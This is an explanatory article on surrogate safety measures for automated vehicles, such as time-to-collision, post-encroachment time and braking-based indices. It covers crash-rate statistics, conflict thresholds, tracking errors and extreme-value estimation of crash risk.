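# Single-number safety measures for automated driving: how they work, what they miss, and what they teach about risk scores for AI agents

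## Why safety is measured without waiting for crashes

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity that engineers compute from ordinary traffic and use in place of crash counts to judge how dangerous a road, a driver or a vehicle is. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and course. Traffic engineers have used such measures since the 1970s to study dangerous junctions. Developers of automated vehicles now use them in the software that brakes and steers, in simulated and track tests, and in the evidence they give to regulators.

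Engineers want a substitute for crash data because crashes are rare, many are never officially recorded, and the data come late. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a crash has to happen, be reported and be mapped before an engineer can respond. Drivers can keep misjudging gaps at a junction for years before its crashes form a visible pattern.

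### How many miles a death rate takes

An estimated 36,640 people died in US traffic in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. A test fleet as deadly as the national average would have a 90 percent chance of driving ten million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence that a fleet is safer than average.

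How long would the record have to be? Two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, worked this out in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treated every mile as carrying the same small chance F of a death. A fleet then gets through n miles without one with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that its vehicles are no worse than F, a developer needs n so large that a fleet as bad as F would have had only a 5 percent chance of such a run:

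(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

At the 2013 death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The 2025 rate gives 272 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projected a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million, because it takes more miles to show that a fleet matches a lower death rate. These are minimums, since they assume the fleet has no deaths. At the 2025 rate, one death during the test raises the requirement to about 430 million miles.

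Estimating the rate itself takes far more driving. A count of x random events has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±1.96√x, so a developer who wants to know the rate to within 20 percent would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.7 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 400 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) lists models from RAND, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye and Volvo that all produced estimates in the billions of miles.

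Fleets have grown since then. Waymo (2026) reported that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 220 million three months earlier. At about 50 million miles a quarter, reaching 8.7 billion miles would take about 42 more years. Further growth will shorten that time, but Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison of deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

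Crash records are beginning to provide enough data to compare safety on less severe outcomes. A large difference between two crash rates takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one, and Waymo's vehicles had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. An independent study covering about 50 million of Waymo's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The case for surrogate measures is therefore weaker than it was in 2016, at least for common crashes in one very large fleet. It remains strong for deaths, smaller fleets, and software not yet on the road. Even Waymo pools miles from many software releases, because each release alone would have too few crashes.

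### Missing crashes and uneven miles

Police records, the usual source for human crash rates, are incomplete. Waymo cites NHTSA's estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. For crashes with only property damage, it gives 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another, which suggests that the figure is uncertain. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor damage, so a raw comparison uses a nearly complete crash count for driverless cars but a partial one for human drivers. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to correct for this, but bases its benchmark for serious injuries on police records without adjustment.

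A count also needs a denominator, called exposure, which is the amount and kind of activity in which the events occurred, usually measured in miles driven. Rates are easy to compare wrongly. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so an analyst who compares its rate with the 1.9 figure will make the company look nearly twice as bad as it is next to human drivers.

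Where the miles are driven matters as much as how many there are. Human drivers have 0.39 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco benchmark, and 0.10 in Phoenix. Rates can also differ widely within a city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, describes a driverless fleet that began testing in parts of San Francisco where the human crash rate was below the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate where it drove rose to over 30 percent above the average. The paper also notes that the federal crash-reporting order does not require mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot compute a crash rate unless the company volunteers its mileage.

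Surrogate measures, such as counts of near misses, also have to be interpreted against the amount of traffic. Ten near misses in an hour is a higher rate per vehicle on a quiet street than at a crowded junction at five in the afternoon.

### The severity pyramid

Instead of crashes, engineers count traffic conflicts, or near misses, which are encounters that would end in a crash unless someone changed speed or course. LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University in Sweden, places conflicts in the transition between normal interaction and accident. Conflicts happen far more often than crashes and unfold in much the same way, so observers can use them to study the causes of crashes.

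Engineers commonly draw the whole range as a pyramid. Undisturbed passages, by far the most numerous, form the base. Above them come encounters in which somebody adjusts early and easily, then slight conflicts, then serious conflicts, where the evasive action starts late and a crash was a real possibility. Crashes fill the narrow top, from dented bumpers up to deaths. (The vocabulary varies. Salah and colleagues keep "near miss" for conflicts beyond some threshold of severity, while many engineers use the two words for the same thing.)

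The pyramid becomes a method of measurement once somebody assumes that the count on one level is informative about the next:

expected crashes = conflicts × p

where p is the share of conflicts that end in a crash. Suppose that p is one in 10,000 at some junction and that observers there count 20 serious conflicts a day. The junction should then have a crash about every 500 days. If the conflicts happen independently of one another, 96 of them fix the conflict rate to within 20 percent, just as 96 deaths did for the death rate. The observers have their 96 in five days. Ninety-six crashes would take more than 130 years.

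All of that gain depends on knowing the value of p for the site, traffic and driver in question. If conflicts involving a new kind of driver end in a crash twice as often as assumed, the estimate will be too low by a factor of two, and counting more conflicts will not correct it.

Waymo's crash data give some reason for caution in using less severe crashes to predict serious ones. The human benchmark has 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death, a ratio of about 18 to one. Waymo's own rates work out at roughly 180 injury crashes and 3 serious ones, or 60 to one. The second ratio is uncertain because three events are very few and the two human rates come from differently corrected data. Still, the ratio may well differ between software and people. Waymo's serious crashes are a smaller share of the total, but a system with few minor crashes and a larger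 share of serious ones would look safer than it was if judged by its minor crashes.

### From brake lights to trajectories

The method began in the late 1960s, when Perkins and Harris, at the General Motors research laboratories, used observers at junctions to count brake lights and sudden lane changes as signs that a driver had just taken evasive action. Other teams added grades of severity. One scale from the 1970s ran from precautionary braking, with minimal risk, to emergency braking or a violent swerve. These grades depended heavily on the observer's judgment.

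In 1972 Hayward proposed a numerical measure, time to collision (TTC), and argued for using its lowest value during an encounter, reached when the two road users are closest to colliding. Post-encroachment time (PET) followed in the late 1970s. It is the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, and it suits crossing paths even when the two were never on course to collide.

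Work on a conflict technique started in Lund in 1973. Observers recorded a road user's speed at the moment they began to brake or swerve, and how much time was left before a collision, then used the two together to identify serious conflicts. An early project, *Relations Between Serious Conflicts and Traffic Accidents*, compared conflicts with accidents at 50 intersections in Malmö. The relation between them depended mainly on the kind of road user involved and the typical speed, so p, as defined above, varied even within one city. Svensson and Hydén (2005) later extended the severity scale down to normal encounters, including those that road users handle well.

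In about 2000, the Lund group began to automate the work. Cameras, roadside laser scanners and the sensors on automated vehicles now track the path of every road user in view, and a computer can calculate TTC for every pair many times a second.

### Four uses of one number

Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the harm it stands for. How valid a measure must be, and in what way, depends on how people intend to use it.

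Road authorities use conflict counts to rank sites. *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, a report by Gettman and Head for the US Federal Highway Administration, specified how to extract conflicts from simulated traffic so that engineers could compare alternative designs for an intersection. Only the order has to be right for this purpose, so the ranking is still correct if the method counts triple the true number of conflicts at every site. The ranking can be wrong if the error differs from site to site, for instance because a bus shelter hides cyclists from the camera at one junction.

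A developer scores a test run to see whether a new version of the software handles a staged situation, such as a car cutting in, better than the old one. Because the situation is fixed, uneven exposure hardly matters, but the score has to be repeatable and respond to small changes in behaviour. Setting a pass mark also requires evidence that danger begins at the chosen threshold, such as the 1.5 seconds of TTC that engineers often use to define a critical encounter.

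A moving vehicle needs the number before the encounter is over. TTC is available in time because the computer derives it from present positions and speeds. Observed PET is known only when the second road user reaches the spot, which is too late for a warning. Noise also matters more in a vehicle. An analyst ranking junctions can average over thousands of encounters, but a vehicle has to act on its latest readings, and one false low value can make it brake hard unnecessarily. Salah and colleagues add that a smoothing filter that needs future samples introduces a delay, which the safety margin has to allow for.

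A safety claim to a regulator is the most demanding use of a surrogate measure, because the developer is claiming that this vehicle, on these roads, will hurt people no more often than a stated limit. To support that claim, the developer needs to know p for its own vehicle and state the exposure honestly; a correct ranking is not enough. Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety framework and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and uses the crash record afterwards to check them. Scanlon and colleagues observe that there is no crash record at first deployment, so any estimate of safety has to come from testing. Developers therefore rely on surrogates most when they cannot yet compare them with that vehicle's crashes.

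### What one number leaves out

TTC and crash rate are both scalars, meaning single values on one scale. A composite score is also a scalar, but it combines several risk factors through weights, products or penalties. Scalars are practical because people can sort them, set limits on them and plot them month by month.

Salah and colleagues prefer to keep four quantities separate: how many road users are exposed to harm, how close a collision is, how bad it would be, and whether the danger is lasting or growing. This is partly because each calls for a different response. For example, an imminent collision calls for immediate braking, while a persistent danger calls for changing the traffic signals in the next cycle.

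A van rolling towards a parked trailer at walking pace and a van closing on a cyclist at 50 kilometres per hour can both have a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds. A composite score can separate the two by adding weight for speed and for cyclists, but somebody then has to decide how much weight a cyclist gets relative to seconds of warning. Combining the factors into a single total also means that good values on some can mask a bad value on another.

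Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on rider safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a robotaxi trip can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. Such a trip adds miles to the crash rate's denominator but no crashes to its count, so the rate improves. Anyone using a single-number safety measure, simple or composite, should ask what it leaves out and whether their decision depends on that information.

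## How time-to-collision and post-encroachment time are calculated

What TTC leaves out follows from how little goes into it. When one vehicle follows another along a lane, an engineer needs only the gap between them and their two speeds:

TTC = gap / (v₁ − v₂) if v₁ > v₂, and infinite otherwise

Here v₁ is the follower's speed and v₂ is the leader's. The gap runs from bumper to bumper, so a computer that tracks the fronts of both vehicles has to subtract the leader's length from the distance between them. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this form. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 15 metres behind a car travelling at 15 metres per second, has a TTC of 15 / (20 − 15) = 3 seconds.

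Those three seconds are a forecast that holds only if neither driver changes speed or direction. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen et al., 2021) defines TTC more generally as the earliest future moment at which the predicted distance between two road users falls to zero. The prediction can come from any model of motion. Analysts usually assume constant speed and heading because this requires no guess about what anyone will do next, but two analysts using different motion models can get different TTCs from the same positions.

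The constant-motion forecast can cause both false alarms and missed dangers. Two cars that meet on a bend, each travelling at 20 metres per second and 60 metres apart, can briefly point straight at each other. Their TTC is then 1.5 seconds, although both drivers are following their lanes. Islam and Das (2026) note in *HERMES* that TTC can also raise a false alarm when a driver has already begun to avoid the collision, and can miss a danger that does not yet show in anyone's current motion.

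### Two cars, five metres apart

Tailgating is the clearest example of a danger that TTC misses. If one car follows 5 metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite, just as it would be if they were 500 metres apart.

Now the leader brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower brakes equally hard one second later. During that second the gap shrinks by ½ × 6 × 1² = 3 metres, leaving 2 metres, and the closing speed rises to 6 m/s. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 6 m/s and the remaining 2-metre gap closes in a third of a second. The cars collide about 1.3 seconds after the leader began to brake. To avoid the collision, the follower would have needed a gap of 30 metres, the distance it covers during its one-second delay.

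TTC reacts late when the leader brakes. A tenth of a second into the braking, it is still 8.3 seconds. It drops below 1.5 seconds after about 0.48 seconds, when the collision is only 0.85 seconds away. TTC overestimates the remaining time because the formula assumes a constant closing speed while the leader is still slowing down.

A variant called modified TTC includes acceleration. It solves

gap = closing speed × t + ½ × relative acceleration × t²

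for t, and a tenth of a second into the braking it gives 1.2 seconds instead of 8.3. That is a large improvement. Before the leader touches the brakes, though, modified TTC is infinite too.

To catch tailgating, a measure has to allow for braking that has not happened. Time headway does this crudely, by measuring how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. Here that is 5 / 30 = 0.17 seconds from bumper to bumper. Regulators in several countries use headway in their advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines, according to Westhofen and colleagues. The rear-end collision risk index, reviewed in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (Li, Anis and colleagues, 2023), compares the two cars' stopping distances, assuming that the leader brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake at 6 m/s², the leader stops in 75 metres. With the 5-metre gap, the follower has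 80 metres to stop in, but it needs 105 (30 before it brakes and 75 after). The index therefore marks the pair as dangerous while TTC is still infinite. Formal safe-distance rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) use similar worst-case reasoning.

### Adding the second dimension

The basic formula also has no term for sideways movement. Behera and colleagues set out an extension, first published by Guo and colleagues in 2023, that works in four steps:

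1. Divide the forward gap by the forward closing speed.
2. Predict how far apart the two vehicles will be sideways at that moment. If the distance between their centre lines is less than a vehicle's width, they will collide and the time counts. If not, set it to infinity.
3. Repeat both steps with the directions exchanged: divide the sideways gap by the sideways closing speed, then check whether the vehicles will overlap lengthways.
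4. Take the smaller of the two times.

Two cars are travelling in neighbouring lanes at the same forward speed, one 2 metres ahead of the other. Both are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and their centre lines are 3.5 metres apart, which leaves a 1.7-metre gap between their sides. One begins to drift towards the other at 1 metre per second. Ordinary TTC is infinite because the forward speeds are equal. Two-dimensional TTC is 1.7 seconds, since the cars will still overlap lengthways when their sides meet.

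Guo's formula assumes that both vehicles point the same way. This assumption fails in a sharp lane change, and fails badly for a lorry whose tractor and trailer point in different directions. Behera and colleagues corrected for this by rotating one vehicle's dimensions and speeds into the other's frame of reference and by treating the tractor and trailer as separate bodies. They then simulated 30 collisions and near-collisions in which a lorry cut in on a car. Their measures identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, while the existing formula identified 7. Because a simulator supplies exact positions, the result is evidence about the geometry but doesn't show how well the measures would work with a real camera.

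Li and colleagues go further by projecting each vehicle's whole outline forward, with whatever model of steering and braking the analyst chooses, and finding the first overlap with another vehicle, an obstacle or the edge of the road. In their simulations, the one-dimensional formula was off by about 20 percent when TTC was below 1.5 seconds and by 300 percent when it was above. Even the smaller error, which applies to the more urgent encounters, is enough to move a TTC from 1.3 seconds to nearly 1.6, across the most common threshold.

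### Turning a curve into one value

Each encounter produces a curve of TTC values, which analysts usually still reduce to its minimum, as Hayward did. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) had people walk towards the fixed track of an automated vehicle and rated each interaction by the lowest TTC during the approach. In *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) simulated 300,000 driving scenarios written by language models, calculated measures such as minimum TTC and headway for each run, and used rules to sort the outcomes into classes such as "unsafe" and "inefficient".

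The Lund observers' choice, the value when a road user starts to brake or swerve, is known as time to accident. Two other summaries, which Minderhoud and Bovy proposed in 2001, take account of duration. With a threshold τ:

time-exposed TTC (TET) = total time during which TTC ≤ τ

time-integrated TTC (TIT) = ∫ (τ − TTC) dt over that same time

These measures can rank the same encounters differently. In an example with τ at 1.5 seconds, one driver brakes late behind a queue, and TTC stays at 1.3 seconds for two seconds. In another encounter, TTC falls to 0.7 seconds, but only for half a second.

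| | Late braking behind a queue | Short, sharp encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum TTC | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| TET | 2.0 s | 0.5 s |
| TIT | 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4 s² | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 s² |

The short encounter is worse by minimum TTC, the long one is worse by TET, and the two are equal by TIT. Westhofen and colleagues consider TIT more accurate than TET because it includes how far TTC fell as well as how long it stayed low. They also say that the best summary in general is not yet known, because no one has done the comparative experiments.

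### Two time stamps

PET is calculated from observed times, without a forecast. An analyst marks the spot where two paths cross and records when the rear of the first road user leaves it (t₁) and when the front of the second reaches it (t₂).

PET = t₂ − t₁

If a cyclist's back wheel leaves the spot where their paths cross at 12.0 seconds and a car's bumper reaches it at 13.2, PET is 1.2 seconds. PET can't be calculated until the car arrives. If the two were never on course to collide, the encounter has no TTC, and only PET shows how close it was.

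In the pedestrian experiment, the researchers could calculate PET only when the participant crossed in front of the vehicle. If the participant walked up to the track and stopped, the encounter had no PET but could still have a TTC. Encounters without a collision course had no TTC. An average of either measure therefore covers only the encounters that have a value for it, and a change in behaviour can alter which encounters those are.

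PET also doesn't account for evasive action. Suppose the driver in the example brakes violently, stops half a metre short of the cyclist's path, waits four seconds and then drives on. PET is now above four seconds, so by this measure the emergency stop counts as safer than the smooth pass, which had a PET of 1.2 seconds.

Several variants make PET available earlier by predicting one or both of the time stamps. The review by Westhofen and colleagues describes predictive encroachment time as the difference between the two road users' predicted arrival times at the crossing point. Salah and colleagues list a version that is calculated after the first road user has cleared the spot, so only the second one's arrival is predicted. These variants can support a warning, but they rely on forecasting, which PET was meant to avoid.

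### Required braking and expected speed change

How hard would the follower have to brake? The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) answers this for a leader at constant speed:

DRAC = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

Since the gap is TTC multiplied by the closing speed, DRAC also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. DRAC therefore differs between the two vans described at the end of the last section, although both had a TTC of 1.5 seconds. The van rolling towards a trailer at 5 km/h needs to brake at about 0.5 m/s², which a passenger would barely feel. The van closing on a cyclist at 50 km/h needs to brake at 4.6 m/s², which is hard braking.

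If the leader is braking and still moving, its deceleration is added to the total. In the tailgating example, by the time the follower brakes, it needs to decelerate at 6 + 6² / (2 × 2) = 15 m/s². An ordinary car on a dry road can brake at perhaps 8 to 10 m/s², so braking can no longer prevent the crash. Before the leader braked, however, DRAC was zero. It shares TTC's weakness because it uses the same closing speed.

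DRAC also has to be compared with the braking available. The brake threat number is DRAC divided by the available deceleration, and a value of 1 or more means that braking alone will not be enough. For the fast van, which has a DRAC of 4.6 m/s², the number is 0.58, comfortably below 1, if its brakes and tyres can deliver 8 m/s². On snow that cuts the available deceleration to 3 m/s², the number rises to 1.5.

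None of these measures contains the harm a crash would do. For that, engineers commonly use Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. In the simplest case, where one road user runs straight into another and the two move off together, it is

Delta-V of road user 1 = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. If the fast van weighs 2,500 kilograms and the cyclist with bicycle 90, the cyclist's speed changes by 48 kilometres per hour and the van's by less than 2. The slow van and a trailer of the same weight would each change speed by 2.5.

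Delta-V has the opposite gap to TTC, because it measures how severe a collision would be but not how likely it is. When a bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour passes a person standing on the kerb, the potential Delta-V is very high, but there is almost never any chance of a collision. Li and colleagues add that the basic version ignores evasive manoeuvres, so it overstates the harm whenever a driver would have braked before the impact.

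### Skill and third parties

A car closing on a stationary one at 10 metres per second from 15 metres away has a TTC of 1.5 seconds, whoever is driving. If its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², it needs 10² / (2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake within the first 0.88 seconds. A driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds stops in time, but one who takes 1.2 seconds hits the stationary car at about 7 metres per second.

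Engineers call that 0.88 seconds the time to brake. It is the better number for judging whether a crash is still avoidable, but it still has to be compared with a reaction time. Westhofen and colleagues warn that models built on human reaction times may not be valid for an automated vehicle. A TTC threshold that separates manageable from dangerous encounters for people could therefore be too strict for software that reacts much faster, or too lenient for software that is slow to recognise what is in front of it.

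TTC, PET and DRAC all describe pairs of road users, but crashes can involve a chain of reactions among several. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian, and the driver behind swerves to avoid the car and hits a cyclist in the next lane. The swerving driver and the cyclist were travelling in parallel, so they had no TTC until the swerve began. An analyst who calculates TTC for every pair and keeps the lowest will find the pair closest in time to a collision at each moment, but won't see that avoiding one collision led to another.

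To deal with this, Islam and Das built HERMES, a neural network that represents all the vehicles and pedestrians at a junction as points linked by their distances, relative speeds and surrogate measures, and gives one conflict probability for the whole scene. When its alarm was set so that 5 percent of harmless sequences triggered it, HERMES detected 95.7 percent of conflict sequences, compared with 81.0 percent for the best rival model that did not represent those links. But Islam and Das decided which sequences counted as conflicts by applying surrogate measures to the same kind of trajectories, so the result shows that a network can reproduce those criteria very well from the surrounding scene, not that the criteria identify the right scenes.

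### Where danger is supposed to begin

To count conflicts from these times, researchers have to choose a threshold. Michelaraki, Orfanou and colleagues trace the common TTC limit of 1.5 seconds to Swedish work in the 1980s (*Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*). *Video-to-Text Pedestrian Monitoring (VTPM)* (2024) classifies a TTC of up to 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict, 1.5 to 3 seconds as a slight one, and anything longer as no conflict. Other researchers count every encounter below 3 seconds as critical, and some have used or tested limits from 1 to 4 seconds.

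PET limits vary more than TTC limits. *Evaluation of Near-Miss Crashes Using a Video-Based Tool* (Kondyli, Schrock and Tousif, 2023) reviewed studies whose limits ranged from 1 to 6.5 seconds. A limit of 3 seconds is common for conflicts in general, and 1 or 1.5 seconds for dangerous ones. An encounter with a PET of 2.5 seconds therefore counts as a conflict in some papers but not in others.

The choice of limit strongly affects how many conflicts are counted. A commercial tool from Transoft Solutions analysed two weeks of weekday video from two junctions in Overland Park, Kansas, and Kondyli and colleagues sampled roughly 10 percent of the encounters in each severity band. The sample held 100 encounters with a PET of up to 2 seconds, 399 between 2 and 3 seconds, and 667 between 3 and 5 seconds. For the same traffic, raising the limit from 2 seconds to 3 would multiply the number of conflicts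 by about five, and raising it to 5 would multiply it by almost twelve. For TTC, the same changes would multiply the count by 2.7 and 4.3.

Some of the disagreement over thresholds is reasonable because the encounters differ. One study in the review by Michelaraki and colleagues treats a TTC above 4 seconds as safe when the pedestrian goes first but accepts 3 seconds when the vehicle does. Another calls a PET of 1.5 seconds or less high-risk only if the vehicle is travelling at 48 kilometres per hour or more, which partly accounts for severity, something PET alone does not measure. But Michelaraki and colleagues also found that even TTC and PET thresholds vary enough between studies to make results hard to compare. A conflict count means little without its threshold, and counts based on different thresholds cannot be compared directly.

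### Errors in the tracks

These calculations depend on accurate positions for all road users. TTC is especially sensitive to position errors because it divides by a closing speed, which the computer usually estimates from small changes in position.

If a camera records ten frames a second and places each object to within 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two successive frames can be wrong by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 metres per second. For a car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, the true TTC is 2 seconds, but this error can reduce the calculated value to 1.4 seconds. The effect is worse for two cars parked 2 metres apart, whose true TTC is infinite, because the same position error can give them a false closing speed of 2 metres per second and a TTC of one second. Taking the minimum TTC over an encounter adds to the problem because it tends to select the frame in which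 the error made the situation look most dangerous.

Tracking errors clearly affect TTC values in practice. In *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2025) ran several detection and tracking methods on video from a vehicle-mounted camera. They calculated TTC for the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in view and compared the spread of values with that from reference tracks. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Object Detection and Tracking Methods for Transportation Applications* (2026), includes this work. It found that the methods captured the general pattern of TTC values but deviated most at the low end, where the dangerous encounters are.

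Kondyli and colleagues timed the sampled encounters by hand, frame by frame, and found that the Kansas tool overestimated both measures, which makes traffic look safer than it is. For encounters that the tool placed below 2 seconds, its average error ranged from 12 to 38 percent for PET and from 11 to 31 percent for TTC, depending on the junction, the weather and the time of day. At one junction in sunny peak hours, the mean PET was 1.79 seconds by the tool and 1.43 by hand. A limit of 1.5 seconds falls between the two. A city that changes its video software could therefore see its near-miss count rise or fall sharply, and it would need to time a sample of encounters by hand to know whether the traffic had changed.

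PET should be less sensitive to measurement error than TTC because calculating it doesn't require speed. A 10-centimetre error in the position of a car travelling at 10 metres per second shifts its arrival time by a hundredth of a second. Islam and Das cite a 2026 comparison by Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau in which automatically measured PET was generally more robust than TTC. But the Kansas figures do not show that advantage, and Liu's thesis reports substantial discrepancies in both measures for individual interactions filmed from the roadside. A tracker can also lose a pedestrian behind a van or swap the identities of two cars as they pass. Salah and colleagues observe that such failures tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first.

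Engineers smooth the tracks before they calculate speeds. This removes many false peaks, but too much smoothing also flattens the peak in deceleration from a real emergency stop. Modified TTC needs smoothing most because it uses acceleration, which is calculated from differences between uncertain speeds.

### Matching the measure to the encounter

Engineers who use these measures know most of this, and they can fairly reply that many of the failures are avoidable because they come from using a formula outside the kind of encounter it was made for, such as applying a rear-end formula to a crossing cyclist. The first, second and last three rows below roughly follow how Salah and colleagues match measures to encounters. The row on close following comes from the tailgating example.

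| Encounter | Suitable measure | When the value exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up with a vehicle on a straight road | TTC | During the encounter | Braking that has not begun; severity |
| Stop-and-go traffic | Modified TTC | During | The same, with more noise |
| Close following at equal speeds | Headway or rear-end risk index | During | Whether the leader is likely to brake |
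| Turning, merging or crossing on a collision course | Two-dimensional TTC | During | Changes of course; severity |
| Crossing without a collision course | PET | Afterwards | Evasive action; severity |
| Turning across oncoming traffic | Gap time (predicted separation) | During | Changes of speed |

Evidence supports matching the measure to the situation. Behera and colleagues doubled the number of sideswipes identified by changing the formula to suit the vehicles, and in the tailgating case a measure based on stopping distances works where TTC fails completely. But the two-dimensional version requires each vehicle's heading and outline as well as its position and speed, and each added input is another possible source of tracking error. Ismail and colleagues, in a 2009 study described by Kondyli and colleagues, calculated TTC, PET, gap time and a deceleration measure from 20 hours of video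 of a Vancouver junction. None of the four measures captured all the dangerous interactions, even though every interaction was between a pedestrian and a vehicle at the same place.

An analyst with a recording can sort the encounters before choosing measures, but the software in a moving vehicle has to do both at once. When another car cuts in, the encounter begins as a lane change and becomes close following a second later, so the software must either switch measures partway through or calculate several all the time. If it calculates several, it may get a TTC of 4 seconds, a headway of 0.3 seconds and a required deceleration close to zero for the same car, and the formulas don't determine which one it should act on.

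## How well near misses predict crashes, for people and for software

When safety measures disagree, an engineer can compare how well each has predicted crashes. The comparison depends on p, the share of conflicts that end in a crash, and measuring p from crash records takes years. Engineers can instead use extreme value theory to estimate p from near misses alone.

### Estimating crashes from the tail

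Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the level of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. Applied to PET at a crossing, it takes four steps:

1. Put a minus sign in front of every PET, so that larger values are more dangerous. A PET of 2 seconds becomes −2, and a crash corresponds to zero or above, because no time then separates the two road users.
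2. Choose a threshold u and keep only the encounters beyond it.
3. Fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to those encounters. It approximates the tail of almost any distribution, provided that the threshold is extreme enough. Its scale, σ, describes how far the values spread beyond the threshold, and its shape, ξ, describes how quickly the tail thins out.
4. Read off the probability that the curve passes zero, and multiply by exposure.

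In one line:

expected crashes = N × ζ × (1 − ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here N is the number of encounters in the period and ζ is the share of them beyond the threshold. If the bracket is zero or negative, the fitted tail ends before it reaches a crash, so the estimate is zero. The same method works with minimum TTC.

Suppose a camera records 20,000 crossing encounters in a week, and 400 of them, or 2 percent, have a PET below 2 seconds. The threshold u is −2. If the fit gives σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.1, the chance that one of these close encounters is a crash is (1 − 0.2/0.3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. At that rate, a year has 20,800 close encounters, so one week of filming gives the engineer an estimate of 0.35 crashes a year at the junction, or about one every three years.

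However, the estimate is sensitive to the shape. With the same σ, a shape of −0.05 gives 6.3 crashes a year, and a shape of −0.15 gives none. (In a real fit, σ would also change and offset part of the difference.) With 400 close encounters, the standard error of the shape is about 0.045, so one week of video isn't enough to tell these three junctions apart. *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) applied the method to PET at 12 signalised intersections. Its estimates agreed with the crash records, within the range expected from chance, at seven of the 12, but they too had a large variance.

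More video would reduce the variance, but it would not help if crashes differ in kind from near misses, because the method assumes that a crash is the far end of the same range. Johnsson (2020), in *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users*, sets out two views of this, which Güttinger described in 1982. In one, a conflict is a set of starting conditions that becomes a crash if the evasive action fails. In the other, a conflict is the result of a successful evasive action, so conflicts and crashes are alternative outcomes.

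PET and minimum TTC fit the second description better, since both record how an encounter turned out. That matters when crashes and near misses involve different kinds of drivers. A driver who looks up in time produces a small positive PET. A driver who is asleep either crashes or, if nobody is in the way, produces a large PET. A tail fitted mostly to drivers who looked up may therefore be of little use for predicting crashes by drivers who are asleep.

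### What validation studies found

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (Gettman et al., 2008) compared simulated conflicts with crash records at 83 intersections in British Columbia. Conflict counts from simulations of the morning peak explained about 41 percent of the variation in crashes between intersections. Conventional models based on traffic volume explained 68 percent, so they would have been better for ranking those existing intersections. Simulated conflicts are more useful for comparing two designs for an unbuilt intersection, because both would carry the same traffic and volume alone can't distinguish them.

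The team also modelled five other intersections in each of four commercial and academic simulation programs. For one intersection at the morning peak, the programs produced 85, 271, 427 and 2,178 conflicts. No single value of p could turn all four counts into the right number of crashes. But all four programs ranked three of the five intersections in the same order by number of conflicts at that hour, so simulated counts may still help to rank sites even if they can't be relied on to estimate the number of crashes.

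Johnsson planned a larger test with real traffic, using three weeks of video from 26 signalised intersections in seven European countries. It failed because the countries' crash records were not comparable and the critical events human observers picked out did not match those the computer calculated. A smaller validation with only the Scandinavian intersections, and a further study of relative validity, indicated that minimum TTC measures safety at least to some extent, and PET to a lesser extent.

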